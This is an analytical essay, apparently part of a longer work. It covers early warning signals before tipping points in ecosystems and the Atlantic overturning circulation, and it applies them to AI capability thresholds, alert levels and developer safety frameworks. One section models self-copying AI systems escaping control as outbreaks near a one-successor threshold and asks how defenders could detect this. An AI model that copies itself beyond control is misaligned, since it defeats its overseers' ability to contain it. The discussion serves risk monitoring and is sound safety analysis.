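In *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions* (2013), Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues used a model of vegetation under grazing to test whether the signals appear only before a collapse. By changing how much vegetation the land could support, they made the vegetation collapse at a fold, decline sharply without a fold, or decline gradually. Variance and correlation rose in all three cases, though less steeply in the gradual one. The researchers conclude that slowing down indicates growing sensitivity to disturbance, whether or not a collapse follows.

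They add that the indicators do not measure the distance to a transition. In the table above, a correlation of 0.42 means the system is 78 percent of the way to tipping, but we know that only because we have the equation. For a real lake, the same correlation could mean almost anything without a baseline from that lake.

The signal can even have the opposite sign. In some models, the valley around the stable state narrows instead of flattening as the transition approaches, so the system recovers faster and variance and correlation fall, according to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*.

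A system can also tip without any slowing. Ditlevsen and Johnsen held r at 0 in their simulation, made the noise stronger, and waited until chance alone pushed the system into the other state. Neither variance nor correlation rose beforehand, because the valley had not changed. They then examined the Dansgaard–Oeschger events, abrupt warmings during the last ice age recorded in Greenland's ice. They found no significant rise in variance or correlation before any of them and concluded that noise had caused the warmings.

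*Direct test for critical slowing down before Dansgaard-Oeschger events* (Lohmann, 2025) measured recovery more directly, using volcanic eruptions as the disturbances. Large eruptions cool the climate temporarily, and averaging over hundreds of them filters out other variability. Recovery did not slow as the abrupt warmings approached, which fits the earlier conclusion. But before the abrupt coolings that ended the warm periods, some of the eight ice-core records showed a larger response and a slower recovery.

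Lohmann also found records in which the statistical indicators rose but recovery did not slow, and others in which the reverse happened. Variance and correlation are therefore an uncertain substitute for measuring recovery time directly.

Warning signals can look more reliable than they are when they are tested only on systems that collapsed. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations in constant conditions, which would die out only if chance took them below a critical size. They selected 266 that had collapsed and examined the period just before each collapse. Variance and correlation were more likely to rise in these populations than in the full set, although no tipping point had been approaching. A population that collapses by chance must have many losses in quick succession, and this can look like the slower recovery expected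 near a tipping point.

A researcher who picks out famous collapses and looks for warnings before them will therefore find too many. The prosecutor's fallacy in the paper's title is confusing the chance of seeing the evidence if a suspect is innocent with the chance that the suspect is innocent given the evidence. A follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), adds that any large chance deviation can mislead in the same way, even if the system then returns to its old state.

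Experiments avoid this bias if researchers choose the systems before any shift has happened. In the whole-lake experiment described in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers added predatory fish to one lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. This is good evidence that the signals can work when the pressure rises slowly and people measure the right things often enough.

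### The Atlantic overturning circulation

When a real tipping point lies beyond a chosen limit, any signal would warn of the tipping point, not the limit. Flores and colleagues report satellite observations suggesting that the Amazon forest has been losing resilience since the early 2000s. They proposed a safe limit of 10 percent of the forest cleared, but the observations would be the same if they had proposed 15 percent.

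The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation is the most closely studied example. It carries warm, salty water north near the surface and returns cold, dense water south at depth. If it weakens, less salt reaches the north, so the surface water there becomes lighter and mixes less with the deep water, which weakens the circulation further. This feedback could give it a tipping point somewhere beyond the climate boundary of 350 ppm of CO2. CO2 passed that boundary in 1987 without any visible change in the circulation. The Florida Current, which is one part of it, has stayed broadly stable since measurements began in 1982.

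*Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) reports up to 250 years of warning before the circulation collapses in a detailed climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. Continuous direct measurements of the whole circulation began in 2004. *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?* (Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks, 2026) estimates that even detecting a long-term trend probably takes 30 to 70 years of data. It also reports large changes in the North Atlantic, including temporary shutdowns of deep mixing in the Labrador Sea between 2021 and 2023, but nobody yet knows whether these are part of a weakening of the circulation.

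Researchers have therefore turned to sea-surface temperatures in the northern Atlantic, which have a much longer record. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) used rising variance and correlation in these temperatures to estimate when the circulation would collapse. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks cite a later study that found such methods too uncertain to give a robust estimate.

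*No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation* (Boers, 2026) compares the temperature record with 27 climate models. Fluctuations in the observed temperatures slow down between 1850 and 2014, but those in the models do not. Boers infers that no other process in the models can produce this slowing, so it probably reflects a change in the circulation, possibly a loss of stability. The inference depends on the models including every other process that could slow the fluctuations.

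The models may be wrong in either direction. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks worry that the deep circulation collapses too easily in them, because it shut down in every model of this generation that researchers ran to the year 2300 with the highest emissions. If the models are right about the shutdown, the lack of slowing in their simulations up to 2014 is little evidence of what happens later.

A signal could also come too late. Critical slowing down relies on the system staying close to its resting state while the control variable changes, but CO2 is rising fast compared with the deep ocean's response. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, simulated a simple fold with a rapidly rising control variable, and variance and correlation did not rise clearly until long after the tipping point. Lohmann also notes that the signals are attractive because they need no realistic model of the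 system, but that without one, nobody can tell whether a slowdown precedes a full collapse or a minor rearrangement.

The speed of warming may matter as well as its size. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026) reports research suggesting that the circulation has no fixed temperature at which it breaks down. If so, keeping it safe would also require a limit on how fast the planet warms. The usual statistics are unreliable in this case. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) reports that, in a simple model of the circulation, they tended to give false alarms in runs that did not tip.

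Signals based on a known mechanism may give better warning. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, tracked how much fresh water the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary. In their simulation, this transport reached a minimum before the circulation collapsed, and reconstructions of the present ocean suggest the real circulation is heading the same way. Van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, found that the simulated Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Satellites have recorded the real Gulf Stream drifting north since 1993, but not jumping.

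Both simulations produced the collapse by adding fresh water to the ocean. MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* that participants at a June 2026 workshop of 61 experts discussed why this may be a poor guide to a collapse caused by warming. Warming weakens the circulation mainly by keeping the ocean from losing heat.

The participants broadly agreed that the circulation will weaken but disagreed about whether it can tip under realistic emissions. They also broadly agreed that statistical warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world. Governments that want to avoid this tipping point therefore have to watch CO2 and the pace of warming, and accept a chosen limit on each.

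### Signals near feedback thresholds in AI

In AI, the strongest candidate for a threshold with a dynamical warning signal is the point where self-copying systems average one successor per copy. Below that point, every outbreak dies out, but more slowly as the average approaches one. An outbreak halves in one generation at 0.5 successors per copy, in about three at 0.8, and in more than 13 at 0.95.

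If small outbreaks kept starting at a steady rate, the correlation between the numbers of copies in successive generations would equal the number of successors per copy. Defenders would see this correlation rise from 0.5 toward 1, and they could also tell how far away the threshold was, because the critical value is known in advance.

Kéfi and colleagues studied a similar threshold, in which plants grow at rate 1 and grazers remove them at rate c. The vegetation recovers at rate 1 − c, so recovery slows to zero as c approaches 1. Variance and correlation peak at that point, even though the plants decline gradually to zero without collapsing.

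Such a signal is less useful for AI. It requires people to observe many failed outbreaks, so AI systems would already have to be escaping control regularly. It also requires the number of successors to rise slowly. If a new model raised that number from 0.5 to 1.3 on the day of its release, the first outbreak to keep growing might be the first warning. Defenders who can count copies well enough to measure correlations can also usually estimate the number of successors directly.

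AI that speeds up AI research would show a different warning sign, a shortening doubling time. In the simple model of that feedback, software has no resting state to return to after a disturbance, so there is no recovery to slow down.

A strong feedback would show up much sooner than a weak one. METR estimates that the time horizon doubles every 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. Suppose, for illustration, that the time horizon doubled at the same pace as software. If each doubling took 0.72 times as long as the last, which matches the highest central estimate of the feedback for language models, the second would take 94 days and fall outside the interval. If each took 0.96 times as long, the first to fall outside would be the sixth, which would start after about 600 days.

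Shortening doubling times are also a late signal, because they appear only after acceleration has begun. More computing power or a better training method can shorten doubling times too, so the shortening indicates a self-sustaining feedback only if it continues while those inputs stay fixed. Developers could test for this by holding computing power and staff constant on one research project while AI takes over more of the work.

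### Measuring the distance and the trend

Lenton (2011) describes early warnings that range from knowing that an event could occur, through judging that it is becoming more likely, to forecasting its timing. Slowing down can show at best that an event is becoming more likely. People can forecast when a chosen limit will be reached because they know exactly where it is.

Suppose a model scores 60 on a test of dangerous ability, the chosen limit is 80, and scores rise by 5 points a month. The developer has (80 − 60)/5 = 4 months of notice. If it tests only every six months, it gets no warning, because the next test comes two months after the model passes the limit, when the score is 90.

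The developer can work out how early it needs an alert. Let L be the line, s the monthly rise in the score, T the months between tests, and P the months needed to prepare safeguards. In the worst case, the score passes the alert level just after a test, and the developer finds out T months later. The alert level therefore has to be no higher than

A = L − s × (T + P).

With tests every three months and two months of preparation, the alert has to allow for five months of growth at 5 points a month. That puts it at 80 − 5 × 5 = 55, so a model that scores 60 should already have set it off. Monthly tests would allow an alert at 65, while tests every six months would require one at 40.

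The same calculation works for planetary boundaries. CO2 is at 426 ppm and has been rising by about 2.25 ppm a year, so at that pace it will reach the high-risk line of 450 ppm in about 11 years. Scientists measure CO2 continuously, and the forecast doesn't depend on any theory of ice sheets or ocean currents. But it only predicts when CO2 will reach the line, and the damage could come earlier or later.

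Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels and the test scores that OpenAI fixes in advance are alert levels of this kind. Anthropic's abandoned sixfold buffer shows the weakness of such levels, since a margin is only as good as the estimate of how far the test score is from the ability that matters.

A developer that gets too little notice can still pause if it is willing to, as OpenAI did with part of its work on Astra. In the formula, a full pause sets s to zero, which gives the developer the preparation time that the alert did not. This works for a model that is still in training, but nobody can pause the collapse of an ice sheet once it has started.

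Underestimating the score or the pace also shortens the notice. If the true score in the example is 65 and the pace has doubled to 10 points a month, the notice falls from four months to six weeks. AI progress has sped up before, when reasoning models arrived, so a cautious developer would calculate its alert level from the fastest recent pace rather than the long-run average.

The choice of measure can matter just as much. Suppose a dangerous task has 20 steps, and a model's reliability at each step has risen from 0.88 to 0.90 in the past month. Its chance of completing the whole task has risen from 8 to 12 percent. If a developer has set its limit at 50 percent and extends the trend in whole-task success, it expects to reach the limit in almost nine months. But a 50 percent chance of completing the task requires a reliability of only 0.966 per step, which the model will reach in little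 more than three months at its present pace. The developer can keep its limit on the whole task, where the harm lies, but it should forecast from the reliability of the steps.

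## Can a chosen limit be wrong, and does it change behaviour?

Knowing the distance to a chosen limit helps only if the limit is in a sensible place and people act when they reach it. Any limit rests partly on factual claims, which evidence can show to be wrong, and partly on a judgment about how much harm to accept.

### Three claims behind one number

Suppose a company sets a limit at a score of 80 on a test of dangerous ability. To defend that number, it has to argue that a model scoring 80 gives attackers a certain uplift, that this uplift adds a certain amount of expected harm, and that this harm is too much to accept.

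Uplift trials can test the claim about uplift. The claim about harm is factual too, but it is harder to test because it also depends on poorly known numbers, such as how many groups attempt an attack. No experiment can show that a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year is too high.

People can still reason about whether a risk is acceptable. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people amounts to ten expected deaths a year. Someone who accepts that risk but would ban a product that predictably kills ten people a year has to explain the difference. Many people think one catastrophe is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many years, which is a reason to accept less risk.

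The earlier formula for extra yearly risk gives a limit of 11 on uplift when there are ten groups, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance, and the acceptable extra risk is 1 in 1,000. Suppose a test score of zero means no help (an uplift of 1) and every 8 points add 1 to the uplift. The limit is then a score of 80. The table shows how this limit should move when one thing changes.

| What changes | Uplift at the limit | Score at the limit |
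|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 | 80 |
| A trial shows that each point adds twice as much uplift | 11 | 40 |
| Investigators find 16 groups instead of 10 | 7.25 | 50 |
| Safeguards now stop one attempt in five | 13.5 | 100 |
| Society decides to accept half as much risk | 6 | 40 |
| A new model scores 80 | 11 | 80 |

A model reaching the limit is not a reason to move the limit. But a company often learns something new then, because its testers can study a model that capable for the first time. Outsiders can ask whether the same finding would have moved the limit when the best model scored 50, and whether the company also tightens its limits when the evidence supports it.

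The absence of a disaster is weak evidence that a limit is too strict. Ten years without a disaster are 99 percent likely if the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000, and 99.9 percent likely if it is 1 in 10,000, so we can't tell from them which risk is correct. The difference matters because the lower risk would justify a much looser limit. If the yearly risk were 1 in 10, ten years without a disaster would be only 35 percent likely, so they are some evidence against a risk that high.

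### How much evidence is enough

Evidence about uplift and harm is never complete, so someone has to decide when it is strong enough to act on. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists make the same kind of decision whenever they accept a hypothesis, and that it is partly ethical because the strength of evidence needed depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

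One objection is that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey (1956) denied that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is a scientist's job, and objected that Rudner's conclusion follows only if it is.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) gives a stronger reason why scientists can't leave all the value judgments to others. In studies of whether chemicals called dioxins cause cancer, researchers compare dosed animals with undosed ones and decide how large a difference has to be before they attribute it to the chemical. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Researchers make similar choices when they classify their data and interpret the results.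 Officials who see only the final result can't correct for these choices.

Uplift trials involve the same choice. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, AI was estimated to multiply success at a typical task by between 0.74 and 2.62. Given this result, a company with a threshold of twofold uplift would do nothing if it required proof that a model had passed the threshold, but would add safeguards if it acted whenever it couldn't rule this out.

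A simple rule shows when the cautious standard makes sense. Let q be the probability that the model has passed the threshold, M the cost of missing this, and S the cost of adding safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Adding safeguards is better when q × M is greater than (1 − q) × S, or

q > S / (S + M).

If missing a dangerous capability is four times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, the company should add safeguards once there is a 20 percent chance that the model has the capability. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1 percent chance is enough. When the harm could be catastrophic, it is therefore reasonable to add safeguards if the company cannot rule the capability out.

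Judgments about harm therefore affect how people test the factual claims, but they don't make those claims matters of opinion. The two standards of proof lead to different decisions about the laboratory trial because the trial was small. A much larger one would probably have led to the same decision under either standard.

### Thresholds that tests could not rule out

Anthropic faced this problem in February 2026, when it assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. According to the model's system card, it scored so high on most of the automated tests that they could no longer help rule this out. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey, in which it asked 16 technical staff whether the model would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to its tools.

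Of the 16 people asked, eleven thought the model was unlikely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, three thought it likely, and two said it already could. Anthropic followed up with the last five because their other answers seemed inconsistent with this view. All five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. The company concluded that none of the 16 believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher in that time.

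Rechecking answers that don't fit is reasonable, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have gone back to the eleven who said no. Rechecking only the yes answers can lower their number but never raise it. If missing a dangerous ability is the worse mistake, the no answers deserve at least as much scrutiny. This survey also deliberately included staff in infrastructure and general research, whereas earlier ones had focused on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models.

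Later that month, Anthropic replaced the threshold with the one about compressing two years of AI progress into one. If a test no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones, that is a good reason to find another test. But it can't by itself justify a higher threshold, because it isn't evidence that automating entry-level research is less dangerous than the company had thought. It is hard to say whether the new threshold is higher, because it is based on the pace of progress, while the old one was based on whether a model could do a particular job.

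OpenAI paused some of its Astra work while it was still unsure whether the model had reached the Critical level, which is better evidence that a threshold can change behaviour. We can't observe what OpenAI would have done without a threshold, but the framework gave staff a reason to act while the evidence was incomplete.

### Limits as targets and excuses

In their 2021 exchange with Steven Lade's group, Hillebrand's team argued that environmental limits tend to become targets. Governments regularly allow larger fish catches than scientists recommend. When scientists give a range because they are uncertain, governments set quotas near its upper end. Farmers use pesticides at the highest permitted dose even where they could halve it with no detectable loss of yield. Hillebrand's team also worried that focusing on thresholds leads people to overlook damage that builds up gradually.

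Whether a limit does good overall depends on how many people increase their use to reach it. Suppose five farms use 20, 40, 60, 100 and 140 units of a pesticide, 360 in total, and the government sets a limit of 80. If only the two heaviest users cut back to the limit, the total falls to 280. If all five move to the limit, it rises to 400. In the fishing example, the problem is instead that governments exceed the advice, though catches might be even larger without it.

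Montoya and colleagues argue that the planetary boundaries framework creates a moral hazard. They say a "safe operating space" encourages people to believe that growth within limits is acceptable and that human activity was once harmless. They expect that people who then see no collapse will think they can go on depleting nature. They also cite advice in Europe to keep forests from reaching a tipping point in timber production by thinning them and planting resilient trees, which they say endangers old forests and the species that depend on them.

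Rockström, Richardson and Steffen replied on the Stockholm Resilience Centre's website that species are dying out 10 to 100 times faster than the boundary allows, so returning inside it would take a major transformation. They said the world crossed the ozone boundary in the late 1980s, came back by phasing out the chemicals responsible, and has stayed inside since. They added that if people relax once they meet a target, they would also relax after meeting the conservation targets their critics praise, such as protecting 17 percent of the land.

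This is a good answer for processes far beyond their boundaries. At the current rate, between 1 and 10 percent of species would die out in a century, compared with 0.1 percent at the boundary. But the answer does not address damage below the boundary. Even at the boundary, species would die out at least ten times as fast as in the fossil record, and someone could cite the framework to call that safe.

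The charge of complacency is more serious for AI because models approach their thresholds from below, and until a model reaches one, its developer can treat the threshold as permission to continue. A rising baseline, such as Amazon's, makes this worse. If each generation of models gives 1.5-fold uplift over the last, as in the earlier example, the sixth gives 11.4-fold uplift over a world without any of them. That exceeds the limit of 11, although no single release crossed it, so the acceptable amount of total harm has grown without anyone arguing that it should.

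One of the critics has since added nearly the opposite charge. Pimm, Davies and Gittleman (2026), in *Out of Africa comes no support for global biodiversity catastrophes*, argue that talk of crossed boundaries is alarmist. They examined 1,623 series of wildlife counts from Africa, mostly of vertebrates. About two-thirds of the series contain no more than four counts. Among those with seven or more, populations were on average growing or close to stable. They warn that alarmist claims help people who want to cast doubt on conservation, and distract from places that need urgent action.

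These data do not show that the biodiversity boundary is in the wrong place, since a chosen limit is not a prediction of collapse. Also, many of the best-studied animals are large mammals, which attract money and protection. But the warning about credibility is sound. If people hear that a boundary is a tipping point, they may feel safe before they cross it and misled afterwards, when nothing visibly happens.

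### Experiments on cooperation

Lade's group argued that people who know a threshold exists can become more cautious and cooperate, even if they don't know exactly where it lies. They cited experiments with fishing communities in Colombia and one on climate negotiations. The climate experiment gives their argument little support, because cooperation collapsed when players did not know the threshold's position.

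For that experiment, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put students in groups of ten without telling them the game was about climate. Each student could buy up to 10 chips at €0.10 and another 10 at €1 for a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each member €0.05. If the pool ended below a threshold of 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group total and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

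When players knew both the threshold and the size of the loss, eight of ten groups reached the threshold. When they knew the threshold but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups reached it. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, groups contributed 77 chips on average, and only one group contributed enough to have any chance of avoiding the loss.

The value of one extra chip explains the difference. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range R chips wide, then within that range each extra chip lowers the chance of the loss by 1/R. To the player who buys it, the chip is worth

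15/R + 0.05 euros.

Once the cheap chips run out, each further chip costs €1, so a player gains from buying one only if R is below about 15.8. At R = 100, a chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group. Everyone would be better off if all the players bought, but each player does better by not buying.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction by varying the range, with ten groups in each version.

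| Position of the threshold | Chips needed for certain safety | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 150 | 8 groups avoided the loss |
| 145 to 155 | 155 | 4 groups were certain to avoid it; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance |
| 140 to 160 | 160 | No group avoided it |
| 135 to 165 | 165 | No group avoided it |
| 100 to 200 | 200 | 1 group had a 7% chance; the rest had none |

As predicted, cooperation broke down when the range of possible thresholds widened from 10 to 20 chips. Real uncertainty is usually worse, because nobody knows the probabilities either. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports an experiment in which groups did particularly badly when the probabilities were unknown. Estimates of how strongly AI research can amplify itself range from well below the critical value to well above it, so a suspected feedback threshold would probably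 do little to make developers cooperate.

None of these experiments told players that someone had simply chosen the threshold. The closest evidence comes from *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), which included a version with no threshold. Players still set themselves a target. Most proposed 100 chips, the best total for the group, and the average pledge was almost 11 chips each. They then gave fewer than 5 each, or 49 per group. The uncertain threshold raised contributions to 77, so the possibility of a catastrophe helped somewhat, but not enough to prevent it.

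This suggests that agreeing on a line is much easier than keeping to it. With a known threshold, 98 percent of players gave at least what they had pledged, compared with 33 percent when there was no threshold. The players were students in a single anonymous game, while governments and companies deal with one another repeatedly and can punish those who break their word. Still, the benefit of a known threshold probably disappears once players know that people chose the line and that nothing happens when they cross it.

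A penalty can replace the threat that a chosen limit lacks. If each member lost €15 when the group fell short of a chosen target, the game would be the same as the one with a known threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this kind of enforcement for the climate. They cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that did not join. With a penalty, a chosen limit has an advantage over a real tipping point, because everyone can know exactly where it is.

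Barrett and Dannenberg also suggest that climate negotiators wanted science to determine the danger threshold because a political one would not be credible. Presenting chosen limits as facts of nature is therefore tempting, but it would be a mistake even on practical grounds. An uncertain natural threshold motivated players only a little, and people who discover the exaggeration may ignore the next warning.

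For AI developers, outside penalties are still weak. California's maximum fine of $1 million is probably much less than a company would gain by releasing a leading model a few weeks earlier. A developer can also avoid the fine by writing a looser threshold. The incentives would resemble those in the successful games only if the penalty were larger and someone other than the developer set the threshold.

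### One line or several

When a single limit has strong safeguards above it and none below, a model just under the limit can add more risk than a more capable model above it. With the numbers from the earlier example, a model with an uplift of 10 falls just short of the limit and adds a yearly risk of 9 in 10,000. A model with an uplift of 12 gets safeguards that stop nine attempts in ten, so it adds only 1.1 in 10,000. With those safeguards, the added risk would not return to 9 in 10,000 until uplift reached 91.

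Graded safeguards reduce this effect. Suppose the developer adds a lower line at an uplift of 4, above which safeguards must stop half of all attempts. The model with an uplift of 10 then adds 4.5 in 10,000 instead of 9. Disputes about measurement also matter less, because a developer that misjudges a model by a few points loses only one step of protection.

Several companies already use more than one line. Jackson and colleagues quote Microsoft's framework, which rates a model High in cybersecurity if it meaningfully helps people of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks. It rates a model Critical if it helps people of low skill find and exploit major vulnerabilities, or enables well-resourced experts to develop new strategies against well-protected targets. OpenAI and the planetary boundaries framework also use two lines each.

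More thresholds mean more tests to run and more wording to dispute. A single number might also be easier for competitors to agree on, though agreement was not the main obstacle in the game without a threshold, where most players proposed the same total. A developer could in principle strengthen its safeguards a little with every small gain in uplift, which would remove the incentive to stay just below a threshold. But outsiders would find it hard to check whether it had complied, and a fixed limit, like the blood alcohol limit for drivers, is easier to enforce.
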